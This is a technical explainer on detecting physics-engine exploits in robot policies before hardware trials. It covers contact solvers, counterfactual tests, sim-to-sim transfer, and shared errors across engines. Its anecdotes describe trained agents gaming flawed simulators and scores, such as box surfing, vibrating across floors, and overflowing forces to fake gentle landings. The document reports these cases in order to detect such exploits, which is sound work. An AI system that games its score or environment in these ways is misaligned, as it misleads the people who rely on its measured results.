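# Detecting physics exploits in simulated robot policies before hardware trials

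## What a physics exploit is and how a simulator makes one possible

A physics exploit is a behavior of a simulated robot that succeeds because of an error in the simulated physics. Developers commonly train a robot's policy, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, in simulation before they run it on a real robot. A training algorithm adjusts the policy over many simulated runs, called rollouts or episodes, so that it scores higher on a task such as walking or grasping. Simulation is cheap, runs much faster than real time, and can't damage a robot. But the score is also computed in simulation, so a stride that works because of a numerical error scores as well as one that would work on a real floor. A real robot running that policy may fall over or break something.

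A physics engine is the software that computes how the simulated bodies move. Common ones include MuJoCo, PhysX, Bullet and Drake. Following an engine through a few thousandths of a second helps show where exploits come from.

### One timestep

A physics engine advances the simulated world in steps called timesteps, usually 1 to 5 milliseconds long. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical simulator into three routines: one for the motion of jointed bodies, one that finds which shapes touch, and one for the forces between them. Simulating the motors adds a fourth operation to each timestep.

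1. Apply actuator forces. The engine turns the policy's commands into forces and torques at the joints, and adds gravity and any other forces it already knows.
2. Detect contacts. The engine compares the shapes and records a signed distance for each nearby pair: positive if there is a gap, zero if they just touch, negative if they overlap. The size of the overlap is the penetration depth.
3. Solve for contact forces. The contact solver looks for forces that stop bodies from moving into each other and that resist sliding. Under the usual friction law, Coulomb's, the sideways force cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the force that presses the surfaces together.
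4. Integrate. The engine converts the total force into an acceleration, and the acceleration into new velocities and positions.

MuJoCo detects contacts before it computes actuator forces, according to *Computation*, the chapter of its manual on the underlying mathematics. The order doesn't matter here because the solver needs both the contacts and the forces.

The rule for the last operation is the integrator. Most robotics engines use one called semi-implicit Euler:

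new velocity = old velocity + acceleration × timestep

new position = old position + new velocity × timestep

A foot falling at 3 m/s travels about 6 mm in a 2-millisecond timestep. If its sole starts 1 mm above the floor and the physics engine registers contact only once shapes overlap, the foot ends the timestep about 5 mm inside the floor. The engine then has to correct this impossible state, and the force it applies has no counterpart in the real world.

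### Hard and soft contact

In idealized hard contact, bodies never overlap at the end of a timestep. Beker and colleagues write this as a condition on the signed distance d, the timestep Δt, the speed v at which the surfaces separate at the end of the step, and the pushing force f:

d/Δt + v ≥ 0 and f ≥ 0, with at least one of the two equal to zero.

The surfaces therefore finish either apart, with no force between them, or exactly touching, with a force pushing them apart. For the foot, d is −5 mm, so v must be at least 5 mm divided by 2 ms, which is 2.5 m/s upward. At that speed a loose 1 kg foot has 3.1 joules of kinetic energy and rises 32 cm, when it should have stopped on landing. If the foot had reached the same depth slowly, because a leg pressed it down or two parts overlapped when the run began, the simulator would have created nearly all of the 3.1 joules.

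Engine makers know this and soften the correction. NVIDIA's engine, PhysX, aims for zero overlap at rest by default but gets there gradually. NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* explains that large immediate impulses would make the simulation jitter unless the timestep were tiny. PhysX starts generating contact points while two shapes are still apart (within 4 cm by default) and increases the force smoothly as they get closer. Developers can also limit how fast the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart (depenetration). Unity, whose game engine uses PhysX, warns that a very high limit can cause instability and a very low one may leave the bodies overlapping.

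MuJoCo allows some overlap between bodies because real materials deform. Its contacts behave roughly like a spring with a damper, so a resting foot sits slightly inside the floor, and MuJoCo does not allow perfectly rigid contact. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, the manual page of a simulator that follows MuJoCo's convention, explains that an overlap decays over a set time constant and that a shorter constant makes the contact stiffer. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, the guide for another engine that can use MuJoCo for its calculations, lists MuJoCo's default as 0.02 seconds. Our foot would then leave the floor at about 5 mm per 20 ms, or 0.25 m/s, with 0.03 joules instead of 3.1. The push still adds energy to the simulation if the foot did no work to get into the floor, and a policy can repeat it many times a second.

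### The counterfactual test

A policy's behavior is a physics exploit if it succeeds in the training physics but fails once one error in that physics is corrected, with the task and starting states unchanged. For example, if a jumping policy clears a bar in 96% of rollouts, but in only 3% after someone repairs the collision code, it was exploiting an error in the collision code.

Everything else has to stay the same, including the policy's parameters, the masses, the floor and the task. The commands can differ, because the policy has to run afresh in P′ and react to what happens there (closed-loop replay). MuJoCo's developers note that even a tiny numerical difference grows once contacts are involved, so feeding in the recorded commands would make almost any policy fail.

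The test separates exploits from badly specified rewards. The best collection of examples is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which contains 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In one, Karl Sims evolved block-bodied creatures in 1994 and scored them on average ground speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. No correction to the physics would stop a tall creature from falling, so the fault lay in the score. The paper classifies such cases as misspecified fitness functions and treats simulator bugs separately.

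*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that covers machine learning more broadly, makes much the same distinction between gaming an objective and exploiting a flawed environment. Its environment category is wider than physics exploits. It includes a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips with its feet off the ground, after the researchers let runs continue when it fell. The researchers had thought this impossible, but as described, the behavior doesn't require incorrect physics.

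An ordinary gap between simulation and reality differs from an exploit. Real motors lag and real floors slope, so a policy that does its task by sound means will usually lose some performance on hardware, but its success doesn't depend on any one error. Suppose the simulated knee has twice the true damping and the policy pushes harder to compensate. When the damping is corrected, the robot overshoots and falls. By the bare test, this would be an exploit, which seems wrong because the extra damping never helped. Retraining in P′ settles the question, though it takes more compute. The policy had merely adjusted to the error if the same stride returns with about the same score, but it depended on the error if the stride never returns.

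Some simulator errors hurt the policy. For example, contact jitter may shake an object out of a gripper, so fixing the jitter raises the success rate. Engineers call any motion or force that comes from the engine's approximations or bugs an artifact. Jitter that hurts the policy is an artifact but not an exploit, and it matters mainly because a check that looks for artifacts will flag it too.

Friction produces the hardest borderline cases between an exploit and an ordinary gap. A leg that pushes at an angle from the vertical needs a friction coefficient at least equal to the tangent of that angle. If the simulated floor has a coefficient of 0.8 and the laboratory floor 0.6, a gait whose largest push angle is 30° needs 0.58 and works on both. A gait that pushes at 37° needs 0.75. With the coefficient corrected, it slips at every push-off and falls, so it is an exploit. A gait that pushes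 at 32° needs 0.62. It might slip a little at the end of each stride, slow from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s and fall in one run out of ten. Most of the success survives, so this is an ordinary gap. The boundary lies somewhere between 32° and 37°, but physics does not determine where, so the developer has to choose a threshold beforehand, for example that losing more than half of the successes counts as disappearance. The developer also has to decide which floor is the true one. If the robot is meant to work on floors from 0.5 to 0.9, a coefficient of 0.8 is not an error, and the 37° gait is a fragile gait that works on some of those floors.

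### Six classes of exploit

The errors sort into six classes, according to where the undeserved help comes from.

1. Integration error. The integrator itself adds energy or motion, typically when something moves fast compared with the timestep.
2. Contact-solver error. The engine throws overlapping bodies apart (ejection), lets one pass through another (tunneling), or holds them together when they should separate (sticking). Tunneling takes little: at 10 m/s and a 5 ms timestep a small ball moves 5 cm per step, and it can skip a 2 cm board without ever overlapping it.
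3. Friction error. The coefficient is too high, or the engine's approximation of friction makes sliding bodies lift off or resting ones creep.
4. Impossible actuation. The simulated motors deliver forces, speeds or combinations of the two that no real motor could, or they push against nothing.
5. Errors in the robot or scene description. A link has the wrong mass, or a collision shape differs from the object. MuJoCo, for instance, replaces a mesh with its convex hull for collisions, so a mug that the developer has not split into convex pieces has a solid block where the opening of its handle should be. A gripper could lift it by the air.
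6. Physics missing from the model, such as backlash in the gears, flexing, heat or damage. Here the correction consists of adding something. A gait that slams its feet down may depend on a gearbox that cannot break.

The classic example of integration error comes from Sims, whose simulator first used a simple Euler method. This worked well enough for normal motion, but errors accumulated in fast motion. The evolved swimmers twitched small body parts quickly, gained what Lehman and colleagues call "free energy", and swam at unrealistic speeds. Modern engines have mostly fixed this problem. MuJoCo, for example, does not offer the plainest form of Euler's method, in which the position update uses the old velocity. However, its developers warn that a fast-spinning free body with uneven inertia can still gain energy under some integrator settings.

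The second case comes from Nick Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used larger timesteps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, and the timestep became so large that their bottom cells sank into the ground before the engine detected the collision. The engine then pushed the cells out, and the creatures vibrated quickly across the floor. The large timestep made the exploit possible, but the energy came from the push, so this is a contact-solver exploit. The team added damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the timestep rule. Because they made all three changes together, it is unclear from the account which one was enough.

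Unlike those bodies, a real robot's body cannot evolve, so a policy cannot shed cells, but it can still vibrate against the floor. The hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues ran in MuJoCo is closer to present-day policy training because its agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward. One team hid behind movable boxes and ramps while the other searched. According to Dharna and colleagues, the seekers learned to carry a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The simulation let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it stood on the ground. A person on a crate cannot do this because there is nothing outside the crate to push against. This is impossible actuation, and a test for it would be to allow the force only when the agent touches the floor, which would end the surfing. The hiders in the same experiment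 used a contact-solver exploit when they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle and it went out through the wall.

The collectors chose these anecdotes for being surprising, and Lehman and colleagues picked theirs from 90 submissions. The anecdotes show that such exploits occur, but not how often. The cause is also sometimes unclear. During the development of the video game NERO, evolved robots wiggled their way up vertical walls, and the only cause given is "a little-known bug" in the game engine, which could have involved friction or contact. The classes also presuppose an engine that people wrote, and a neural network that imitates a game has no separate integrator or contact solver. Dharna and colleagues include an agent that trained inside such an imitation of the game Doom and moved in ways that kept the monsters' fireballs from forming.

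### Why the score cannot serve as the check

Testing the policy on more rollouts in the same engine does not help expose an exploit, because every episode contains the same physics error and the exploit works each time. More training tends to make the problem worse, because the policy learns to rely more heavily on small simulator errors that increase its reward.

An unexpectedly high score can be a sign of an exploit. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected slow progress but got nearly perfect solutions almost at once. The evolved controllers demanded forces so large that the number overflowed and registered as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing. *Evolution of Sustained Foraging in 3D Environments With Physics* (Chaumont and Adami, 2011) reports that, among legged creatures evolved to walk to food, unusually high fitness early on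 was also usually a sign of a bad strategy. Some creatures fired their motors so violently that they flew into the air and landed near food by luck. A high score is weaker evidence of an exploit late in training, when high scores are expected, and an exploit that adds 10% to walking speed doesn't look suspicious at any stage.

A useful check must either change the physics and test whether the policy still succeeds, or inspect quantities that the score ignores, such as energy, overlap and torque. Chaumont and Adami made limited use of the second approach. Before scoring a creature, they discarded it if it was prone to numerical instability or if its parts overlapped at the first timestep, mostly to avoid wasting computer time.

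A catch is an alarm set off by the simulator error that a policy exploits. A miss is the absence of an alarm on such a policy. A false alarm is an alarm on a policy that would still succeed if the error were corrected. Suppose a developer checks 20 policies, 5 of which exploit simulator errors, and the check raises an alarm on 6, including 4 of the 5 exploits. If the exploited errors set off those 4 alarms, the check has made 4 catches, 1 miss and 2 false alarms. If harmless jitter in the gripper sets off the alarm on a policy that exploits friction, the check has still missed the friction exploit. An alarm over an ordinary gap also counts as a false alarm, although the developer may find it useful.

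## Running the policy in a second physics engine

The most common check, called sim-to-sim transfer, is to run the finished policy in a physics engine other than the one it trained in. If a gait works only because PhysX pushes a sunken foot out of the floor in a particular way, it should fail in MuJoCo, which pushes differently. The check flags a policy if its success rate in the second engine falls below a threshold the developer set beforehand, such as half its rate in the training engine.

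Running the policy in a second engine is a cruder test than the counterfactual test, which corrects one error and leaves everything else unchanged. Switching engines changes the integrator, contact solver and friction model at once, and each replacement has its own errors. A drop in the success rate is therefore a reason to look for an exploit, but it doesn't prove there is one.

### The protocol

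Most of the work goes into making both simulations describe the same robot. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, and their settings make a convenient example. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint 50 times a second. A simple controller turns the target into a torque, in newton-meters (N·m):

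torque = 20 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.5 × joint speed

The numbers 20 and 0.5 are the controller's gains, with angles in radians.

1. Export the policy. Save the network together with whatever processes its inputs and outputs, such as the scaling of sensor readings and the memory of past ones. Do no further training.
2. Match the joint order. The network receives joint angles as a bare list. One engine may list all four hips first, and another all three joints of the front left leg. Without a correction, the policy sends knee commands to a hip.
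3. Match the units and the control rate. A gain of 20 N·m per radian, typed into a field that expects N·m per degree, makes a joint 57 times too stiff. Wu and colleagues train with 5 ms timesteps, so each command lasts 4 timesteps. In an engine with 2 ms timesteps it has to last 10. If someone leaves it at 4, the policy acts 125 times a second instead of 50.
4. Match the robot and the scene: masses, gains, motor inertia, friction and starting states. Motor inertia is easy to miss. A rotor behind a 10:1 gearbox resists acceleration as if it had 100 times its own inertia, so a rotor of 0.0001 kg·m² adds 0.01 to a leg that may have only 0.02. Leave the contact solver alone, because its differences are what the check is for.
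5. Confirm the match with simple motions. Bjelonic (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, compares a real robot with its simulation by hanging it in the air and swinging its legs at 0.1 to 2.0 Hz, and the same test works between two engines. A sudden change of target exposes a missing rotor: with the gains and inertias above, the leg oscillates at 3.9 Hz with the rotor and at 4.6 Hz without it. On the floor, a 15 kg robot that stands still should press down with 147 newtons in both engines. A block on a slope with a friction coefficient of 0.6 should start to slide at 31°.
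6. Run many closed-loop rollouts. In the protocol of *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), for example, a robot that learned to walk in Isaac Sim walks in MuJoCo for 1,000 seconds and gets a new velocity command every 10. The success rate is the share of those 100 segments without a failure.
7. Compare success rates and behavior. With 200 separate rollouts per engine, a fall from 95% to 80% is nearly five standard errors, so it is real, though well short of the one-half threshold. With 20 rollouts it is 19 successes against 16, which could easily be chance.

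Behavior should be compared as well as success rate, because the success criterion can be too loose to reveal an exploit. Suppose a policy shuffles across the floor at 0.5 m/s in PhysX by vibrating its feet, but only vibrates in place in MuJoCo. If success means not falling, the policy scores 100% in both engines. Average speed, time on each foot and torque would all show the difference.

Isaac Lab's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer*, a guide to NVIDIA's robot-training software, includes a working version of step 2 for PhysX and Newton. The user writes a file that lists the same joint names twice, once in each engine's order. A script then reorders the observations before they reach the policy and the commands after they leave it. An earlier version of the guide covered only transfer from PhysX to Newton, which the developers had tested on two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and H1, and one quadruped,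 ANYmal-D. They have since added the Go2 and transfer from Newton to PhysX. The script assumes a walking policy whose observations start with readings from the robot's base, followed by those from the joints, so a grasping policy needs new code. The example commands run 32 robots at once, but the guide gives no pass mark, so the user has to set one and count the robots that pass.

The check is getting easier to run. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that Isaac Lab 3.0 lets researchers switch between PhysX and Newton solvers. But according to Isaac Lab's *Newton Physics Integration*, Newton has mainly run in Isaac Lab on MuJoCo-Warp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. Running a MuJoCo-trained policy in Newton with that solver therefore hardly tests it in a second engine.

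### Why paths diverge

Two engines won't produce the same path even for a sound policy. If the body moves forward at 1 m/s and a foot touches down one 2 ms timestep later in the second engine, the body is 2 mm further along at touchdown. A body balanced at height h above its feet tips like an upside-down pendulum, and a small error grows in proportion to e^(t√(g/h)), where g is gravity and t is time. For h = 0.3 m, the 2 mm error grows to 35 mm after half a second, and the robot falls within a second unless something corrects it. A policy running in the second engine makes that correction, but a replay of recorded commands can't. Even with the correction, the two robots may be half a meter apart after a minute, with opposite feet on the ground, while both walk well, so the developer compares outcomes rather than paths.

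Contact makes outcomes irregular even within one engine. Chung and Pollard (2016), in *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, rolled a one-meter cube in Bullet, DART, MuJoCo and ODE. They first sent it down slopes of 0° to 30°, where they could calculate the correct number of rolls, and tuned each engine to match that number as closely as possible. A steeper slope should never give fewer rolls, but in Bullet the cube lost most of its spin at the first impact on the 26° slope. In ODE it rolled twice on the 21° slope when it should have rolled once. They then pushed the cube on flat ground for a tenth of a second and recorded which face ended on top. With gentle pushes, the top face changed in a regular pattern. Above about 50 newtons, the cube sometimes left the ground, and nearly identical pushes could leave different faces on top.

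They also found that accuracy and regularity can conflict. The MuJoCo settings that worked best on the slopes gave irregular results on flat ground, while ODE was very inaccurate on the slopes but very regular on flat ground. The tests used engine versions from 2015 and early 2016, so the ranking is out of date. But the sensitivity comes from contact, so a single failed rollout in a second engine is weak evidence.

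Open-loop replay is still useful over very short intervals. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov) measures drift over short intervals because, once two simulations have drifted apart, further differences may be correct physics. A developer can do the same between engines by loading a recorded state into the second engine, applying the recorded commands for 20 ms, noting the difference, and then loading the next recorded state. If the engines agree to a tenth of a millimeter while a leg swings, but the foot then leaves the floor at 2 m/s in one and 0.2 m/s in the other, the developer knows that the disagreement is in the contact and which 20 ms interval to examine.

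### Does a pass predict success on the robot?

Isaac Lab's developers write that policies that pass this test "are much more likely to succeed on real robots". They give no figures, but they report that a Newton-trained walking policy worked on a real G1. Testing the claim properly would mean running both passing and failing policies on hardware, and few people want to risk damaging a robot with a policy that failed in MuJoCo.

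Wu and colleagues trained policies in IsaacGym, an NVIDIA simulator built on PhysX, using their own method and three earlier ones (CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ). They scored the policies in MuJoCo on seven kinds of terrain and ran them on a real Go2 robot.

| Method | MuJoCo score (0 to 1) | Sideways pulls survived | Tile stairs | 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.671 | 18/20 | 85/85 | 17/20 |
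| CTS | 0.579 | 11/20 | 18/85 | 0/20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8/20 | 24/85 | 0/20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7/20 | 12/85 | 0/20 |

The policy that clearly wins in MuJoCo also clearly wins on the robot. The order of the other three is less certain. It matches the MuJoCo order for the pulls, but 11 against 7 out of 20 could be chance, and CTS and HIM swap places on the stairs. The 85 counted on the stairs also seem to be individual steps, in which case one early fall would lose dozens of them. The score combines success with smoothness, joint limits and other measures, so the table supports a ranking but doesn't give a pass mark.

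They also took one policy that did well in training and badly on the robot, and compared its measurements in each simulator with motion capture. On average, the tracking measure was off by 0.056 in MuJoCo and 0.088 in IsaacGym, and the safety measure by 0.012 and 0.033, respectively. I would expect almost any second engine to have some advantage like this, because training had already fitted the policy to IsaacGym's errors.

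A second simulator is useful only to the extent that it resembles the robot's real environment. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared policies' success in Isaac Lab with their success on hardware and found a correlation of 0.65 for pushing a T-shaped block but only 0.24 for routing a rope. Simulators also tend to overestimate success. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), 67 pairs of simulated and real episodes had different outcomes, and in 57 of them the policy succeeded only in simulation.

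*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) used a second simulator in place of the robot for most of its trials, because comparing methods took thousands of them. A coding agent, a language model that writes and tests software, developed each policy as a program through experiments in one simulator. It then had five trials on the robot or its stand-in to repair the program. Programs for moving plates and scanning barcodes went from MuJoCo to Isaac Sim, and programs for folding towels went from an engine called FLASH to MJWarp Flex. In the second simulator, the agent could see camera images and outcomes, but not the simulator's internal state or code.

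| Task family | Stand-in, no repairs | Stand-in, after repairs | Real robot, no repairs | Real robot, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | 27% | 94% | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Towels | 36% | 67% | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| Barcodes | 1% | 85% | 0/10 | 8/10 |

In both the second simulator and the real robot trials, unrepaired programs mostly failed and repaired ones mostly worked. The success rates matched less closely. The real towel task was folding in half, and repaired programs succeeded only 19 times out of 50 on the two simulated versions of that task, so the second simulator was harder than reality. The agent also made separate repairs for each target. The experiment therefore supports using a second simulator to compare methods, but it is weaker evidence about whether a particular program that passes there will work on the robot.

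### PolySim and its theorem

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, give the fullest picture of how policies fare across engines. They trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 14 motions of varying difficulty in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, and tested it in MuJoCo as well. A rollout failed if the body parts were ever more than half a meter from their intended positions on average. These are the success rates of policies that trained in one simulator:

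| Trained in | IsaacGym | IsaacSim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

PolySim trains one policy in several simulators at the same time. Training in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis together raised success in MuJoCo to 56.4%. This is 52.8 points higher than training in IsaacSim alone, the gain reported in the abstract, but only 6.4 points higher than training in IsaacGym alone. IsaacSim and Genesis together reached 10.0%, so including IsaacGym may account for much of the gain.

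They then ran policies from several simulator combinations on a real G1, and all of them worked without further training. They report no success counts and did not test a single-simulator policy on the robot for comparison. The deployed policies had also been trained with randomized physical parameters, unlike those in the MuJoCo test. The deployment shows that the method can produce policies that work on the robot, but it doesn't show how well a MuJoCo score predicts real-world performance.

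The theorem concerns why mixing simulators should help. For every state and command, a simulator predicts what happens next. Call its worst prediction error Δ. Lei and colleagues measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the predicted outcomes to turn them into the real ones. For any policy, the expected scores in simulation and in reality then differ by at most

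γ/(1 − γ) × L × Δ

Here γ is the weight of each timestep's reward relative to the one before (at 0.99 the first factor is 99), and L is the most that the expected score can change per unit of distance between states. A mixture draws each prediction at random from one of the simulators. If some mixture has a smaller Δ than every single simulator, it also has a smaller bound. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that reality is closer to a mixture than to any one simulator.

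Mixing simulators doesn't cancel out errors in opposite directions. If a real foot slides 10 mm, and one simulator predicts 6 mm and another 14 mm, an equal mixture predicts 6 mm half the time and 14 mm half the time, so it is still off by 4 mm on average. As long as the state and command fix the real outcome, a mixture has a smaller worst error than the best single simulator only when the simulators have their worst errors in different situations. For example, if one is off by 2 mm in landings and 10 mm in slides, and the other by 10 mm in landings and 2 mm in slides, an equal mixture is off by 6 mm on average in both, so the worst error falls from 10 mm to 6 mm.

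The theoretical argument has two further gaps. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller difference between simulation and reality, so the proof relies on the assertion that some policy reaches the bound. Also, the theorem's mixture can switch simulators at every timestep, whereas PolySim keeps each simulated robot in one simulator. The MuJoCo results support the method better than the theorem does.

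### Held-out engines

A second physics engine gives an independent test only if the developer used it neither to train nor to select the policy. Lei and colleagues had good reason to keep MuJoCo out of training. Their policy, trained in three other simulators, scored 92.9% in IsaacGym and 100% in IsaacSim. Either score would have looked like a success, but training had rewarded the policy for whatever worked in those simulators. The policy could even learn a separate exploit for each simulator, since the way a foot bounces may reveal which one it is in.

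Using MuJoCo scores to choose among policies weakens MuJoCo as an independent check, just as training in it does, but is easier to overlook. Suppose 20 saved versions of a policy would each succeed in 60% of MuJoCo rollouts, and the developer tries each version 25 times and keeps the best. The winner will score about 78% through luck alone. New rollouts of the winner will correct for that luck, but if it won partly by exploiting MuJoCo's physics, the exploit will inflate the new score too. Wu and colleagues chose the best of three training runs for each method by its MuJoCo score, so MuJoCo was not strictly held out in their comparison. A developer who wants to select policies in MuJoCo needs a third engine for the check.

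### False alarms and false comfort

The one-half threshold would flag six of the nine transfers between different simulators in PolySim's results. Exploits are unlikely to explain all six. IsaacGym and IsaacSim are both built on PhysX, but the IsaacSim policies fell from 95.7% to 14.3% in IsaacGym, even though Lei and colleagues had matched friction, gains, timesteps and masses as closely as they could. These policies had trained without randomized parameters, and some were probably just fragile.

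Calibration can also cause false alarms. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty et al., 2026) describes how engineers tune rotor inertia, joint friction and delays until a simulator moves like the real robot. These values may not suit another simulator, because they can compensate for quirks of the first. If the first engine adds a little damping of its own, engineers will set joint friction slightly too low, and the leg will overshoot in an engine without that damping. Repeating the calibration takes a lot of work, so teams stay with one "validation sim", which the paper calls simulator lock-in. The second engine is therefore usually less accurate, and a sound policy may fail in it.

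One way around lock-in is to retrain. For Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, researchers trained a walking policy in Isaac Lab with no joint friction, delay, or torque and speed limits. They then trained a second policy to imitate its motion in a MuJoCo model that engineers had validated against the robot, and deployed the second policy. That policy learned the gait without ideal motors, so the gait evidently didn't depend on them. But this method doesn't test the first policy in a second engine, and MuJoCo can't provide an independent check on the second policy, which was trained in it.

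A few extra runs help to distinguish a bad match between the engines from an exploit. If a policy that already works on the real robot also fails in the second engine, the match is probably bad. If a policy trained in the second engine works in the first, the joint order and units are probably right. Even a success rate near zero can have a small cause. Hu and colleagues' barcode programs started near zero in Isaac Sim and improved sharply after a single trial and repair. The developer should not keep adjusting the second engine until the policy passes, because the adjustments may recreate the error that the policy exploits.

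A very robust controller causes the opposite problem, because it can hide differences between engines. Erez and colleagues cite a comparison of ODE, Bullet, Havok and Vortex that found no significant differences with SIMBICON, a walking controller. They attribute this to SIMBICON being so robust that the choice of engine hardly matters. Someone who used it to compare two engines would conclude that they match, and might then trust them with a less robust policy. This is why step 5 uses simple motions. Robustness can also hide part of an exploit. If a policy gets 30% of its speed from contact errors, it may still finish every rollout in the second engine, only more slowly.

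### Classes caught and missed

This check works best on contact-solver exploits. The sunken foot from the earlier example hops 32 cm under idealized hard contact but only 3 mm under MuJoCo's defaults, so a policy that relies on the hop fails there.

The check is weakest on errors that the developer copies from one engine to the other, and step 4 consists largely of copying. Matching a setting removes a possible false alarm, but the check can then no longer test that setting. Before hardware trials, *Walk the PLANC* (2026) instead runs its humanoid policies in a MuJoCo model with independently chosen dynamics, contact and motor settings. This makes a pass stronger evidence against an exploit, but it also makes a failure harder to explain, because the different settings could have caused it.

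| Class of exploit | Caught if | Missed if |
|---|---|---|
| Integration error | The second engine has a more accurate integrator or a shorter timestep | Both engines use the same integrator and timestep |
| Contact-solver error | The engines separate overlapping bodies differently | A fast ball passes through a thin board in both |
| Friction error | Only one engine's approximation makes feet stick or lift | The developer copies a coefficient that is too high |
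| Impossible actuation | The second engine has a separate motor model with realistic limits | The developer copies a motor model without limits |
| Error in the robot or scene description | Only one engine fills in the handle of a mug | Both engines load the same wrong mass |
| Missing physics | The second engine includes the missing effect, such as gear backlash | Neither engine includes it, which is the usual case |

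## What agreement between engines does and does not show

A developer whose policy passes in a second engine will usually trust it more. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two engines make their errors independently.
2. An exploit depends on an error in one engine.
3. The policy succeeds in both engines.
4. So its success probably doesn't depend on an exploit.

If the premises were true, an exploit would survive only if the second engine happened to contain an error that also helped the policy. But engines have a lot in common, so the first two premises are often false. Comparing simulators cannot reveal an error they share, called a common-mode error, because it helps the policy in all of them. The third premise is easy to observe, but it means little if the policy ran only in conditions where the engines hardly differ.

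### What engines share

The developer copies much of the setup from one engine to the other, usually including the robot file, collision meshes and motor model. Suppose a real knee motor delivers 40 N·m when it is still but only 15 N·m at 20 radians per second, while the simulated motor delivers 40 N·m at any speed. A jump that needs 30 N·m at 20 radians per second will work in both engines but not on the real robot. The error is in the copied motor model rather than in either engine, so the second premise fails.

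The engines also share assumptions. Most robotics engines treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid and model friction using only Coulomb's law with one coefficient. They often use the same integrator. Legged Robotics' *SimBenchmark*, an older comparison by the developers of the RaiSim engine, lists semi-implicit Euler for all five engines it covers. It lists an alternative only for MuJoCo, the more accurate fourth-order Runge–Kutta method.

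Sometimes the engines share collision code. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) lists MuJoCo, Drake, Bullet and ODE as users of the same collision library, libccd. PhysX has its own code but implements the same standard algorithms. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for finding contact points, in which none was right in every test, and they point out that a contact solver can't correct these errors. If the collision code puts a contact in the wrong place on a box's edge, two very different solvers that use it will both apply their forces there.

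Two platforms with different names may run the same engine. *ComplexMimic* (Pan and Zhao, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid in Isaac Gym to imitate recorded human movements in furnished rooms, then ran it in Isaac Lab without further training. It used the same half-meter criterion for failure as PolySim.

| Method | Isaac Gym | Isaac Lab |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexMimic | 90.6% | 76.9% |
| PHC | 85.3% | 61.2% |
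| MaskedMimic | 87.2% | 54.8% |

The Isaac Gym figures are for the TRUMANS dataset. Pan and Zhao don't name the dataset for Isaac Lab, so part of the drop may come from different movements. Both platforms normally run on PhysX. The test, which Pan and Zhao present as generalization across simulators, therefore shows how well a policy tolerates a new platform's default settings and a fresh import of the scene. If a policy exploits an error in PhysX's contact solver, that error may well be present on both platforms.

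Success rates fell by 14 to 32 percentage points between platforms that probably share an engine, so a large difference in results doesn't show that two simulators have independent errors. They can differ in many small settings and still share the error that a policy exploits.

### Three contact laws

Engines differ most in how they compute contact forces, but even there they start from the same three laws. For two touching surfaces, let fₙ be the force that pushes them apart, vₙ the speed at which they separate, fₜ the friction force, vₜ the sliding velocity and μ the friction coefficient.

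The Signorini condition is the hard-contact condition from earlier, here for a gap of zero. The surfaces can push but not pull, and the push ends when they separate:

fₙ ≥ 0, vₙ ≥ 0, fₙ × vₙ = 0

Coulomb's law limits the size of the friction force:

|fₜ| ≤ μ fₙ

The maximum dissipation principle fixes its direction. Of all the friction forces that Coulomb's law allows, the actual one removes energy fastest. For sliding surfaces, this means full strength, straight against the motion:

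fₜ = −μ fₙ vₜ / |vₜ|

Suppose a foot presses down with 100 N on a floor with μ = 0.5 and slides east at 0.2 m/s. Friction is then 50 N due west and removes 10 watts. A 50 N force pointing 60° away from west would also satisfy Coulomb's law, but it would remove only 5 watts, so it would break the third law, the maximum dissipation principle.

No method is guaranteed to find a solution that satisfies all three laws at once. Le Lidec and colleagues describe how engines make the problem easier by relaxing one or more of the laws.

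| Contact model | Engines | What it relaxes | Typical artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear complementarity | Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART | Coulomb's law and maximum dissipation | Grip depends on direction |
| Cone complementarity | MuJoCo, Drake | Signorini condition | Sliding bodies lift off |
| RaiSim's own | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | Friction points slightly the wrong way |
| Nonlinear complementarity | None of the above | Nothing | The solver may not finish |

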